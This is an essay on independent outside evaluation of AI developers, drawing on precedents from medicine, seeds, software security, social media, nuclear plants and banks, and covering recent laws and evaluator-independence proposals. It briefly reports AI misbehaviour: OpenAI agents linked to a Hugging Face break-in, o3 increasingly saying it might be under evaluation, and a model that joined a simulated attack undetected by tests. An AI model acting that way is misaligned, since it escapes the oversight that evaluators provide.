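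Withdrawals before publication can also bias the results. METR let the four companies in its risk report withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. Suppose ten developers accept a similar arrangement and evaluators find a serious problem at four of them. If three of those four withdraw, readers see seven reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%. METR names four participants, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and withdrawn.

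METR discloses other influences on that report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices may have been sensible, but a count of the problems in the report would miss any that were left out or redacted.

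Developers also don't publish a list of the safety questions they have examined, so even a complete record of outside discoveries would not show what share of internal examinations had been good enough.

It's unclear what should count as a miss. Anthropic's staff apparently didn't know about some of the flaws Rein found. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and June, but the company didn't act on what it meant. An outsider might have helped in either case, by finding the flaw at Anthropic or by asking OpenAI why the test was still running. Anyone counting misses would have to treat the two cases alike or leave one out.

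These cases refute the claim that outside work is always redundant once a capable developer has looked. They can't show whether Rein's three weeks were typical or lucky. To estimate how often outside work finds something new, outsiders would have to repeat a random sample from a full list of a developer's completed safety examinations and publish every result, including those where they found nothing new.

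## How other industries handled research on their own products

Medicine comes closest to having a complete list of companies' studies of their own products. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those in which the drug failed. Researchers can then compare the FDA's files with what the company published.

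Several kinds of business, including drug companies, study their own products first and control something outsiders need to study them, such as trial results, seeds, software licences or user data. Their experience gives some idea of what happens when outsiders depend on the maker's permission, and which remedies work.

### Medicines

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, so they can choose what to test and may decide what to publish. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review of 75 papers, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. There was too little evidence on harms to show whether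 the two groups differed.

Companies may sponsor trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce some of this gap without any bias. But Cochrane found that poor methods, as measured by the standard checks, could not explain the gap. Company studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets the real treatment). An AI evaluator who checks only whether a developer ran its tests properly could miss the same kind of bias.

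Some of the bias probably comes from the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawless without showing doctors whether a competitor's drug works better.

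*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles from several fields on this earlier stage of research. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry favours research on products and activities it can sell. Like the counts of AI papers, these studies can't show that money changed anyone's choice. Seven others are more convincing because they used internal company documents, which showed companies promoting topics that supported their legal and policy positions. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI developers' internal documents.

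The main remedy for unpublished results is registration. A sponsor announces a trial publicly at the start, before it knows the result, so that it can't hide a failure. American law has required this for many trials since 2007. Sponsors must currently register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report results within one year of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

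Reporting did improve. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared journal articles with the FDA's files. For 12 older antidepressants, journals had accurately reported only 11% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive. For four newer ones, approved between 2008 and 2013, the figure was 47% (7 of 15). Journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by half as much, 0.05 on a standard scale compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The newer drugs' effect in the FDA's files was 0.24 on the same scale. The law may not be the only cause of the improvement, because medical journals had begun requiring registration in 2005, and 15 trials is a small sample.

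Compliance is much worse across trials in general. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% in total. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside the US government. So outside researchers also leave results unreported, though perhaps more often because they lack staff than because they fear bad news.

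The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely required by law to report results still had none in the public registry. It wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them of the requirement. At that point the agency had listed only eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA renews criticism of trial sponsors over transparency*. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

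Even results posted in a public registry may not establish what happened in a trial. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the journal article for 74% of the late-stage trials they examined from leading journals.

A registry is useful even when the regulator rarely punishes anyone, because it shows which results are missing. DeVito and his colleagues could name the sponsors who hadn't reported. If an AI developer abandons a safety test after a bad result, outsiders usually don't know the test existed.

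AI developers would find it difficult to register every test they run, though. A drug trial takes months and has a fixed question, while a developer can run thousands of tests in a day, many of them just to see whether the test works. A register that included them all would be nearly unreadable. It might be more practical to register only the tests a developer intends to rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

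### Genetically modified seeds

A doctor can generally buy two approved drugs and compare them without their makers' consent. American crop scientists could once do the same with seeds, pesticides and fertilisers. But buyers of genetically modified seeds had to sign an agreement, described on a tag on every bag, that banned using the seed for research.

In February 2009, 24 corn insect scientists from public institutions in 17 states complained to the Environmental Protection Agency. By then, more than half of American corn carried a gene that makes the plant toxic to certain insects. The scientists wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about this corn. They kept their names off the public record because nearly all of them needed the seed companies' cooperation for their work.

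The seed companies did allow some research. But Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* reports that the scientists' spokesman, Elson Shields of Cornell University, complained of "selective denials and permissions" that depended on how friendly or hostile a scientist seemed.

*Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (2010), by Sappington, Ostlie, Shields and six other scientists, describes the effects in more detail. A scientist who wanted to compare several companies' seeds needed a separate agreement with each, and any company could withdraw if its product seemed to be losing. A scientist who got an unexpected result had to ask permission again before following it up. Universities often wouldn't let staff start a study that a company might interrupt.

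The EPA disqualified many of the most experienced scientists from its advisory panels because it regarded their agreements with seed companies as ties to industry. AI evaluators could easily end up in the same position, since they can't study a developer's internal systems without signing an agreement.

This evidence comes mostly from the people affected, and nobody counted the studies that the tags prevented. The companies had reasons for restricting research that AI developers would recognise. They had invested heavily in the seeds and didn't want to help competitors. They also worried that opponents of genetic modification would exploit badly designed studies.

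In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association invited both sides to a meeting in Ames, Iowa, which produced a set of principles. Under these principles, each company would sign a multiyear agreement with a university or public agency, whose scientists could then do most kinds of research without asking permission each time. The association's executive committee approved the principles in September. But the companies refused to remove the research ban from the tag, and antitrust law prevented the association from forcing them all to adopt the same policy.

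The wording soon proved ambiguous. Scientists wanted to breed insects that could survive the toxin to help them study how pests become resistant. Two large companies said informally that the principles allowed this, but two others said they did not.

*Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (Resilience, May 2010) reported that Monsanto and others had made some concessions, but that researchers still found the companies reluctant to allow independent analysis. *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts* (Welsh, Glenna and colleagues, 2015) surveyed entomologists in universities and industry and found that limits on research remained and were probably keeping some knowledge about the crops from the public.

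Of these cases, the seed tags most resemble the terms that AI developers impose on uninvited researchers. In both, a company sells a product to almost anyone and uses the sales contract to restrict research on it. The 2009 agreements suggest that companies can stop requiring approval for individual projects without giving up their patents, and that scientists should settle disputed cases in writing before they accept a general promise.

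But seeds are harder to misuse than some AI models, which might help a stranger break into a computer or make a pathogen. AI developers therefore have a better reason than seed companies to check who is doing the most dangerous kinds of research. The seed agreements covered only scientists at public institutions, and a similar arrangement for AI would leave out nonprofits such as METR and independent researchers.

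### Software

Some software companies let customers test a product but not publish the results. In 1983 David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that forbade customers from publishing such tests without its permission. Other database companies copied it, and these terms are still called DeWitt clauses.

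The companies had an argument for the clauses, because a database's speed depends heavily on its settings and a competitor could choose ones that made a good product look slow. But the clauses also blocked fair tests. Academics often got around them by calling a commercial product something like "System X", so readers learned that one of the products was slow but not which one. METR's report on four AI developers had a similar drawback, since it deliberately avoided comparing them.

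Courts and competition have weakened these restrictions a little. In 2003 a New York court ordered the antivirus company Network Associates to stop using a term that banned reviews without its consent. The state's attorney general had sued after the company used the term to demand that a magazine retract a poor review. Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021, during a public argument with a competitor about whose product was faster. But many companies kept their clauses, and no general rule has replaced these clauses.

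Computer security changed much more. Companies used to threaten legal action against researchers who found flaws. In 2000 a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton defeated most of the copy protection methods that a music industry group had challenged the public to break. In 2001 the industry warned that publishing the work could expose the team to legal action, and the team withdrew its paper from a conference. The team then sued for the right to publish, and presented the paper that August after the industry said it would not sue.

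In 2013, Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop researchers from publishing a paper about a flaw in the chips that keep thieves from starting many makes of car. The researchers had told the chip's manufacturer about the flaw months earlier. The paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed. If only that sentence needed to stay secret, the two-year delay protected very little. It gave the companies more time to address the flaw, but cars already on the road were difficult to fix.

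Over time, security researchers and companies settled on an arrangement in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed period to repair it, and then may publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. In 2022 it said that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline may have helped, but companies had other reasons to speed up, including an increase in attacks.

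Security researchers also gained some legal protection in the US. In 2015 the government exempted some good-faith security research from the copyright law that the music industry had invoked. In 2020 it ordered most federal agencies to publish rules for reporting flaws and to promise not to recommend legal action against people who followed those rules in good faith. The safe harbor proposals for AI borrow much of this approach.

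The software industry's approach to disclosing flaws doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. Once a company has patched a program and its customers have installed the update, publishing the flaw is fairly safe. A jailbreak, however, may keep working in some form after the developer has tried to block it, and may also work on other companies' models.

Security researchers also had more bargaining power than AI researchers do. They could usually buy the program or the car and study it at home, so a company that ignored them knew they might publish anyway. An AI developer can close a researcher's account before she has finished. Security research on websites is a closer comparison, because it also takes place on the company's own servers. Companies mostly chose to allow this research, often offering rewards for it, but they still decide which parts of the site a researcher may test.

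### Social media

Facebook, now owned by Meta, has both shut researchers out and invited them in. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University studied political advertising with a browser extension called Ad Observer, which sent them copies of the ads that Facebook showed to volunteers who installed it. This let the researchers check Facebook's public archive of political ads against what people saw.

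Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of people working on the project, which also cut off their access to its tools for studying ads and posts.

Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that it was complying with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It had some reason to worry, since an academic's app had earlier gathered the data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused. But an FTC official wrote to Facebook two days later that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook may still have acted out of concern for privacy.

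Before the 2020 election, 17 outside academics and a team of Meta researchers began planning joint studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. The academics took no pay from Meta. They registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the content of their papers, although Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds.

The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation over three months. In another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

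Outsiders could not have changed people's feeds on this scale without Meta. The project also produced results less favorable to the company. A paper based on data from 208 million American users found that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news on Facebook. Most stories that fact-checkers rated false circulated mainly among conservatives.

Meta's research project with academics had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for future work. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only for information they knew existed.

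In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues criticized the study in Science, pointing out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds had fallen by at least 24% during the experiment. The researchers had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual, and Meta's ordinary ranking might have performed worse. The original team had warned that its results might not hold in other circumstances, and nobody showed that Meta made the changes to influence the study. Still, a company can affect an experiment on its own product even when it lets the academics write what they like.

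The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents also started with incomplete records, but they could check those records against the agents' message board. Evaluators can test copies of an AI model without involving customers, which makes many of their experiments easier than Meta's. But if they wanted to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, they would need the developer to vary the product for consenting users, as Meta did.

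The European Union has since moved part of the decision to regulators. Since October 2025, researchers can apply under its Digital Services Act for internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. National regulators decide who qualifies, and they make the final decision if a platform asks for changes to protect trade secrets or security. It is too early to say how well this works. The law also gives researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing that access.

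### Nuclear plants and large banks

Nuclear plants and large banks also know more about their own operations than any outsider, but that doesn't let them keep inspectors out. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspections in both industries, in meat production, and under international nuclear safeguards as precedents for putting evaluators inside AI companies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It hires the inspectors and usually assigns at least two to each plant. The operator must give them office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual checks for security and radiation safety. OpenAI's chief executive promised AI evaluators something similar in 2026, but a nuclear operator must provide it to keep its licence. Plant staff also must not warn one another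 that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

At the largest national banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) have long worked on site throughout the year. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Banks and nuclear plants largely pay for their own supervision through fees to their regulators, so inspectors don't depend on a company choosing to hire them. In AI, by contrast, Brundage and colleagues describe access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

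An inspector who works in the same building for years may start to see things the way the company does, or may hope for a job there. Regulators try to limit this. The NRC has generally moved its resident inspectors after seven years at most, and American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised.

These rules don't always prevent failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors were at the plant throughout the years of corrosion. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant run past the date its staff had first wanted the reactor shut down for inspection, partly to spare the owner the cost. The agency's managers made that decision, so moving resident inspectors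 more often wouldn't have prevented it.

A similar failure occurred at Wells Fargo, where employees opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, learned in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about staff gaming those targets. The OCC's own 2017 review concluded that the examiners had not followed up properly. A 2009 report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had already found that the New York Fed's examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised.

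These cases show that an inspector with full access can still overlook a warning or fail to act on it. They don't show that resident inspectors do worse than visitors would, because failures attract investigations, while a problem that an inspector notices early may never become public.

Compulsory access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports on plant safety, but bank examinations are confidential, largely because a critical report could start a run on the bank. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better for the public in this respect, since METR may publish its assessments without the company's approval. But unlike the OCC, which can order a bank to change its practices, METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

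Rules for AI inspectors would be harder to write. A nuclear inspector can compare a pump with its approved design and the conditions of the plant's licence. AI evaluators have few agreed standards of that kind, and the model they study may be obsolete in six months. They would need to spend more of their time on open inquiry, so it would be especially useful if they could ask awkward questions without worrying that the company won't invite them back.

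## Laws, public institutes and proposals for independent assessment

AI developers promise to use outside evaluators, but they usually word the promise so that they can decide when. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies, which provide for outside tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) also says companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm or supplement their own work.

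If developers didn't control outside assessment, someone else would have to choose the evaluator, pay for the work, set its scope, grant access, control publication and act on the results. Laws have begun to take some of these decisions away from developers, but most still let developers choose their own evaluators.

### What the laws require

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator the power to examine models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Act scheduled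 these powers to start in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses them.

Researchers outside government have to rely on the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Developers choose these evaluators, and don't need them if the model is no riskier than a comparable safe one or if an early search for qualified people found none.

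The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories promise free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators, who can read the models' chains of thought and test the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

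These promises are much more generous than ordinary terms of service. But the developer still applies its own criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. The access is also intended for research on "systemic" risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a psychologist who wants to study dieting advice would probably not qualify. And a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

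California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they use third parties to assess those risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These requirements don't entitle outsiders to test a model or see internal documents, and a developer could in principle comply by writing that it rarely uses third parties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the law with New York's RAISE Act, which also relies mostly on developers' own accounts.

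The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether it complies with the act's rules on safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Only Illinois requires the audit, but its auditors will presumably examine much the same framework that a developer publishes for California.

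A developer that retains an auditor still chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The audit is also a form of claim testing, so it may cover only what the developer has claimed. If a company promises in its framework that staff will review every serious alert within a day but doesn't explain how they decide which alerts are serious, the auditor may check only whether the reviews happen on time.

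The Illinois act lists subjects that every framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models. A developer therefore can't avoid questions about internal use by leaving the subject out, though it still writes the commitments that the auditor checks. The act also sets requirements on access and on the publication of audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

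In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI assessors. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. Official designation would make it harder for a company to present a friendly consultant as an independent auditor. But these laws mainly regulate people who offer assessments, and CIO Dive does not mention any requirement for developers to accept one.

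State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Twenty days later, President Trump presented the White House Accord, a voluntary document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

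Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced plans to expand such work, so the accord may matter more for the other four. But NPR notes that evaluators have no uniform rules. A company could keep its promise by commissioning a narrow review from a firm it knows well.

| Measure | What it takes out of the developer's hands | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the Commission or its experts can examine a model | Little, once the Commission decides to act |
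| EU code of practice | Whether to use outside evaluators, and long delays to publication | Whether to sign, and which evaluators to accept |
| California SB 53 | Whether to disclose its use of third parties | Whether and how to use them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether to have an annual audit, from 2028 | Which auditor to hire, and the detailed commitments |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for assessors | Whether to hire one |
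| White House Accord | Nothing that a court could enforce | Evaluator, scope, access and publication |

### When a government keeps evaluators out

Britain's AI Security Institute is funded independently of developers but relies on them for access to new models, which it tests before release under voluntary arrangements. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, although it had let similar American bodies test the model. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

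Anthropic said that only some American organisations had the model. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He pointed out that nobody outside the US had access and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

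Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies didn't confirm the request, but a British official did, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

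Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because a model that is good at hacking might reveal weaknesses in government networks, and each additional group with access gives someone another way to steal or misuse it. But the official also said that the policy applied "because they're American companies", which is an argument from ownership and doesn't explain what harm the British testers might do.

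The request resembles a developer's claim that it should examine its model before anyone else. Testing second does little harm if the first examination is quick, but if American officials finish the day before a release, British testers can't find a flaw in time to delay it. It is also unclear how consistently the government applied the policy. The official said the policy covered every new frontier model, yet the institute had tested Astra before release, perhaps because American testers had already finished.

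As far as has been reported, the companies could legally have refused the request, but they had reason to take it seriously. Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Britain replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented.

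The reversal let developers share models with Britain again, but the institute still has no right to them. It needs each developer's consent and, in practice, the American government not to object. The European Commission has a legal right of access, so a similar American request about the Commission could force a developer to choose between refusing the American request and paying a fine.

### Terms for working inside a developer

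Where no law gives evaluators access, they have to negotiate it with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists seven matters for the two sides to settle: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns.

Charnock and colleagues would start independent assessments with three subjects: how a developer monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. They give evidence that a test of the finished model can miss what happens earlier. While OpenAI trained o3 on capabilities, the rate at which the model said it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. They also report that Anthropic's automated tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, which had a strong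 tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

With a broader scope, evaluators are less likely to overlook a problem, but their results can be less reliable. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the paper, told NPR that going from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. The field still has trouble evaluating even the simplest systems well. This is a reason to report uncertainty plainly, and perhaps to start with a few subjects, as the paper suggests.

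Their recommendations on access would shift the burden of justification from evaluators to developers. Evaluators would start with employee-like access, and a developer could refuse a request for more only if it had a specific reason and told them what it was. For example, if a company withheld staff messages about a failed test because they contained customers' names, the evaluator could ask for a copy without the names. She wouldn't know to ask for that if the company had simply called the messages out of scope.

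But the developer would still decide whether its own reasons for refusing were good enough. The paper doesn't propose an independent person to settle disputed requests, as a judge might when one side in a lawsuit withholds documents. In a case like Apollo's dispute with OpenAI, written reasons would at least show what the evaluator had asked for and what the company had refused.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should be present continuously, because developers often change their models and safeguards. A company that decides when to invite evaluators may choose times when it expects favorable findings. Inspectors in some other industries arrive unannounced, which makes it harder to prepare a misleading picture. Unannounced visits would be difficult at an AI company, where visitors may need vetting, special laptops and supervision.

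Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, subject to narrow redactions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. The paper also considers letting developers block publication of the findings if they disclose that an assessment took place. More companies might then participate, but readers could mistake participation for a clean result. The final recommendations don't include this option.

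Publishing findings doesn't oblige a company to fix anything, so the proposal would require a named senior employee to deal with them. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases could eventually go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues concede that reporting to government may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because companies may not invite evaluators who could report them.

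Companies also worry about leaks, since evaluators working in their offices may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. The paper suggests restricted laptops, activity logs, limits on taking notes out of the office, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs immediately. But some precautions can keep evaluators from learning what they need to know, since an engineer may not say that a safeguard is broken if a company escort is listening.

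A written assessment could also end up in court. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank. Evaluators could agree to warn the developer of any legal demand for an assessment, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep secrets confidential. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will mostly have to accept the risk that an assessment exposes wrongdoing, since finding problems is part of its purpose.

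The shortage of evaluators will probably be a harder problem than the cost. METR has six people working at Anthropic. If five developers each hosted three teams of that size, they would need 90 evaluators, and more if the teams rotated. Many would have to leave other work, including testing models before release. For developers, much of the setup is like onboarding new employees, and the expense may be small compared with that of an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

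Voluntary assessment can also penalise the companies that agree to it. Suppose two developers have equally poor monitoring but only one invites evaluators. The evaluators' report may damage that developer's reputation and give lawyers evidence against it, while customers assume that its competitor is safer. A duty on every large developer to undergo assessment, like the one in Illinois, would remove most of this disadvantage. Until such duties are more common, governments could reward participation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with especially strong requirements for health and defence.

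### Who appoints the evaluators and who pays them

Even an evaluator with good terms may worry about whether the developer will invite it back. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, addresses this concern in the letter that many researchers signed in September. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would exclude evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with it. Faculty would probably not qualify because of Accenture's business with Anthropic.

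The signatories also want each developer to use several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators could speak directly to the board, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report. The letter doesn't say who should provide that funding.

The Forum's members would benefit from these arrangements, and critics doubt that the members themselves are independent enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many financial and staffing ties among the Forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations.

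The AEF-1 checklist covers an evaluator's employment by the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not a job she has just left or hopes to get. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

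Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar control by one of the developer's competitors. He gives the example of Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and has Anthropic as an investor. The announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But a competitor's investment could still give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh, just as hoping for a job at the developer could make an evaluator too lenient.

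He goes too far in calling the evaluations clearly captured, since a conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding. METR's page on the Anthropic assessment, which he links to, also has a section disclosing how METR did the work. Still, the Forum could easily close the gaps he found by asking about the previous four years and any current job talks, and by keeping people with serious conflicts from deciding the conclusions.

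A voluntary standard also needs someone to enforce it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation or punish poor work in other ways, which would make it riskier for auditors to keep passing developers without checking their claims.

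The proposal grades audits by four levels of assurance. The first relies heavily on what the company provides, and is about the best that AI evaluators do now. The second involves more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the third level or the fourth, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Publishing the grade would help readers distinguish a brief review of company documents from a thorough investigation.

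Because AI evaluation has few agreed standards, an accrediting body that set its rules too early might reward firms for completing a checklist. It might also let established evaluators keep out newcomers with better methods. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of a "checkbox exercise". They also propose specialty endorsements, which could leave room for newcomers by accrediting small specialists for particular subjects.

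Supervising auditors doesn't change who pays them. In American financial auditing, the audited company still pays, though a committee of its board chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' embedded assessments | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Not settled, but no payment tied to findings |
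| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Developer, from independent organisations | Not settled, but funding must survive bad findings |
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Presumably the developer, from accredited auditors | Not settled; they want alternatives to payment by the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Presumably the developer |
| Commission evaluations under the EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission |
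| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government |

A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. Suppose five developers each contributed $20 million a year, and a board with no developers on it used the $100 million to hire and assign evaluators. A company that disliked a report couldn't cut that evaluator's pay. If contributions were voluntary, though, the company could still threaten to withdraw its fifth of the money. A compulsory fee, like those that nuclear plants and banks pay to their regulators, would prevent this.

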